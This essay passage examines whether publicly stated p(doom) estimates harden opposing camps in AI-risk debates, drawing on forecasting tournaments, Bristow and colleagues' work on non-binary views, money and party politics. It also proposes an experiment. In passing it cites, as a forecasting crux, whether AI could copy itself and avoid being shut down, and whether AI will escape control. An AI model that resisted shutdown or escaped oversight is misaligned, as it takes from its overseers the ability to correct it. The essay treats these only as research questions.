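These revisions show that people don't treat their numbers as permanent. But Hendrycks and Mowshowitz both moved further from the skeptics, as they would if their camp were hardening, though AI's rapid improvement in those years also gave them reason to. Destiny moved towards the opinion of the person he was arguing with, but he doesn't belong to either camp and had less to lose.

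People who lower their numbers and stay in the group are better evidence against hardening. Besides the forum member who announced a drop from 5% to 1%, a forecaster on LessWrong has described raising their p(doom) from 70% to 80% and later lowering it to 60%. The rise made the forecaster ask whether they could be doing something more useful, and the fall gave them some confidence that the work was succeeding. Neither change seems to have threatened anyone's membership. But we hear mostly from people who stayed. Evaporative cooling is about the people who leave, and someone who quietly decided that the risk was 2% and stopped going to the meetings would leave no post behind.

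Leaders of rival companies have also agreed in public, even though one of them has sued another. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Their agreement doesn't show that the camps had softened, because the three men were never on opposite sides of this question. All three had signed public warnings about AI in 2023.

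### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, has twice brought together people who disagree about such risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions). Participants worked through four stages, alone and in groups, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

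The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups, which was widest on AI.

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when p(doom) was a phrase that a few safety researchers used among themselves. The fashion for displaying numbers began in 2023, so it wasn't what kept the two groups apart in 2022.

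To find out what did, the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change somebody's estimate.

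| Median answer | Worried group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
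| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |

The worried group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The groups had moved slightly closer together, though not always because of each other. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to the danger after GPT-4.

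Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2.

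The groups disagreed mainly about how the world tends to work. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so killing everyone by 2100 would be extraordinarily fast. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. They were also readier to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. Either identity protection or honest disagreement about what counts as evidence could explain this stubbornness, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

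The study comes close to testing one part of the hardening claim, though it wasn't about identity signals. The organisers sorted people by their p(doom), named the two sides and had them argue for eight weeks, and the sides didn't move apart. One person in the skeptical group put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when referring to the other side, because he thought he was concerned about the risk too. Another said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance both called for the same response from governments. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary from a careers charity close to effective altruism, also stresses that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years.

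The study's conditions were unusually gentle, however. Participants argued in private with moderators present, and nobody was collecting followers. There were only 22 participants, and no comparison group argued without knowing each other's numbers. The skeptics were mostly professional-minded forecasters, so the study provides no evidence about how accelerationists behave. Rosenberg (2025) later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the method's limits.

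One finding does suggest how a camp could get stuck. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume their peers had learned something, and only partly because they like to agree with them. Either way, if everyone waits for the others to move, a group can stay at 25% even though each member would be willing to go lower. Displaying numbers might then help, because the others would notice when one person moved.

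### More than two sides

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, dispute the idea that there are two camps to harden. They were writing about the quarrel between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with extinction, but they say in the summary that the lessons also apply to the quarrel between accelerationists and more cautious people.

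Bristow and colleagues point out that people disagree about many separate questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether a few companies are gaining too much power, whether open-source models are dangerous, and how much anyone can control where the technology goes. Someone's position on one of these is an imperfect guide to the rest. They also list groups that fit neither stereotype, such as security specialists, open-source programmers, regulators, and the "d/acc" followers of Vitalik Buterin, who want to speed up defensive technologies in particular. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier counts three sides instead of two.

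Some people don't fit in any camp because they agree with all of them. Flourish's *On the frustration of agreeing with everyone about AI* (2026) is by a programmer who worked on artificial life in the 1990s and describes having "every major position" in his mind at once. Using a very fast Chinese model was like a drug to him, and he sympathises with both the accelerationists and their opponents. If he gave a p(doom), it would leave out nearly everything he wrote.

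Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, the political science term for opinions lining up so neatly that each person belongs to one side on every question. Sorting makes it easier to stereotype opponents. It also removes the people they call surprising validators, who publicly break with their own side and so make the other side easier to listen to. One of their examples is safety advocates who tell other safety advocates to stop talking about p(doom), as King did when he complained that it had become an in-group signal.

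Asking everyone for a single number could encourage readers to sort people into camps by their answer to one question. A list puts two people at 30% side by side, though they might want opposite policies on open-source models. But people in different camps can also give similar numbers, as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton do. The number may still reflect a real difference between camps. Bristow and colleagues say that one of the root differences between the two groups they studied is arguably how likely people think it is that AI will escape control.

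Bristow and colleagues support their argument with many references, some of which they withheld to protect individuals. They did no count, so their paper establishes that people with mixed views exist but not how common they are. Field's two clusters suggest that many of these opinions do go together among experts. Bristow and colleagues also say that the press and social media exaggerate the conflict, and that people who believe the exaggeration may bring the conflict about.

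### Money, parties and real disagreement

Several other causes would have to be ruled out before blaming the numbers for the hostility of 2025 and 2026, and money is the most obvious. Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the firm and its founders have put $115 million into the 2026 midterm elections. On the other side, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction seriously. Campaigners now pay for videos too, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI had 1.8 million views.

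Money can keep the camps quarrelling whether or not anyone displays a probability. If Andreessen's private p(doom) rose to 5%, he would still own the same shares and have the same reasons to oppose a pause, and a safety organisation would still need donors if its staff lowered their numbers. Money probably also explains why the quarrel is loudest when a law is at stake.

Party politics explains less. Bristow and colleagues observed in a 2024 revision of their paper that both the left and the right included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who didn't. Since then, "doomer" has become a term of abuse in the White House. Even so, in August 2026 a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, jointly introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the bill as a national version of the safety laws in California and New York, with published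 safety plans and incident reports. A Republican would be unlikely to sponsor such a bill if p(doom) had become a marker of party identity, as climate change has.

The forecasting studies also found real disagreement among people with no obvious financial or partisan stake in the answer, and it was already wide in 2022. Two groups whose estimates of the chance that everyone will die differ by a factor of hundreds would probably fight even if p(doom) had never caught on.

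No study has separated the effect of displaying numbers from the effects of labels, money, party and honest disagreement, but a randomised experiment could. The organisers of an AI conference could randomly assign volunteers with differing opinions to discussion groups. Some groups would begin by stating their p(doom), others by saying whether they were doomers, accelerationists or skeptics, and the rest would go straight to their reasons. Everyone would privately give a number beforehand, at the end and six months later, and would say whether they would like to talk again with the person who disagreed with them most.

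The organisers would need to keep questioning anyone who dropped out, to separate changes in people's views from changes in who stayed. If the average rose among those who remained while no individual's number changed, that would be evaporative cooling. If the same people's private numbers moved apart, they would have become more extreme. The study would have to be fairly large because members of a group influence one another, so 60 groups of five would count as roughly 60 observations, not 300. If the groups that stated numbers were no more divided than those that went straight to their reasons, critics would have to look for the harm elsewhere, perhaps in the labels.

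The 2023 study allows another test, because its participants wrote down what would change their minds and most of the questions they chose will have answers by 2030. The skeptics mostly expected to become more worried if evaluators demonstrated the dangerous abilities on their list, and the worried group expected to become less worried if years passed without them. Anyone who doesn't change her mind once the answers are known will have to explain what she has learned since 2023 that she couldn't have foreseen.
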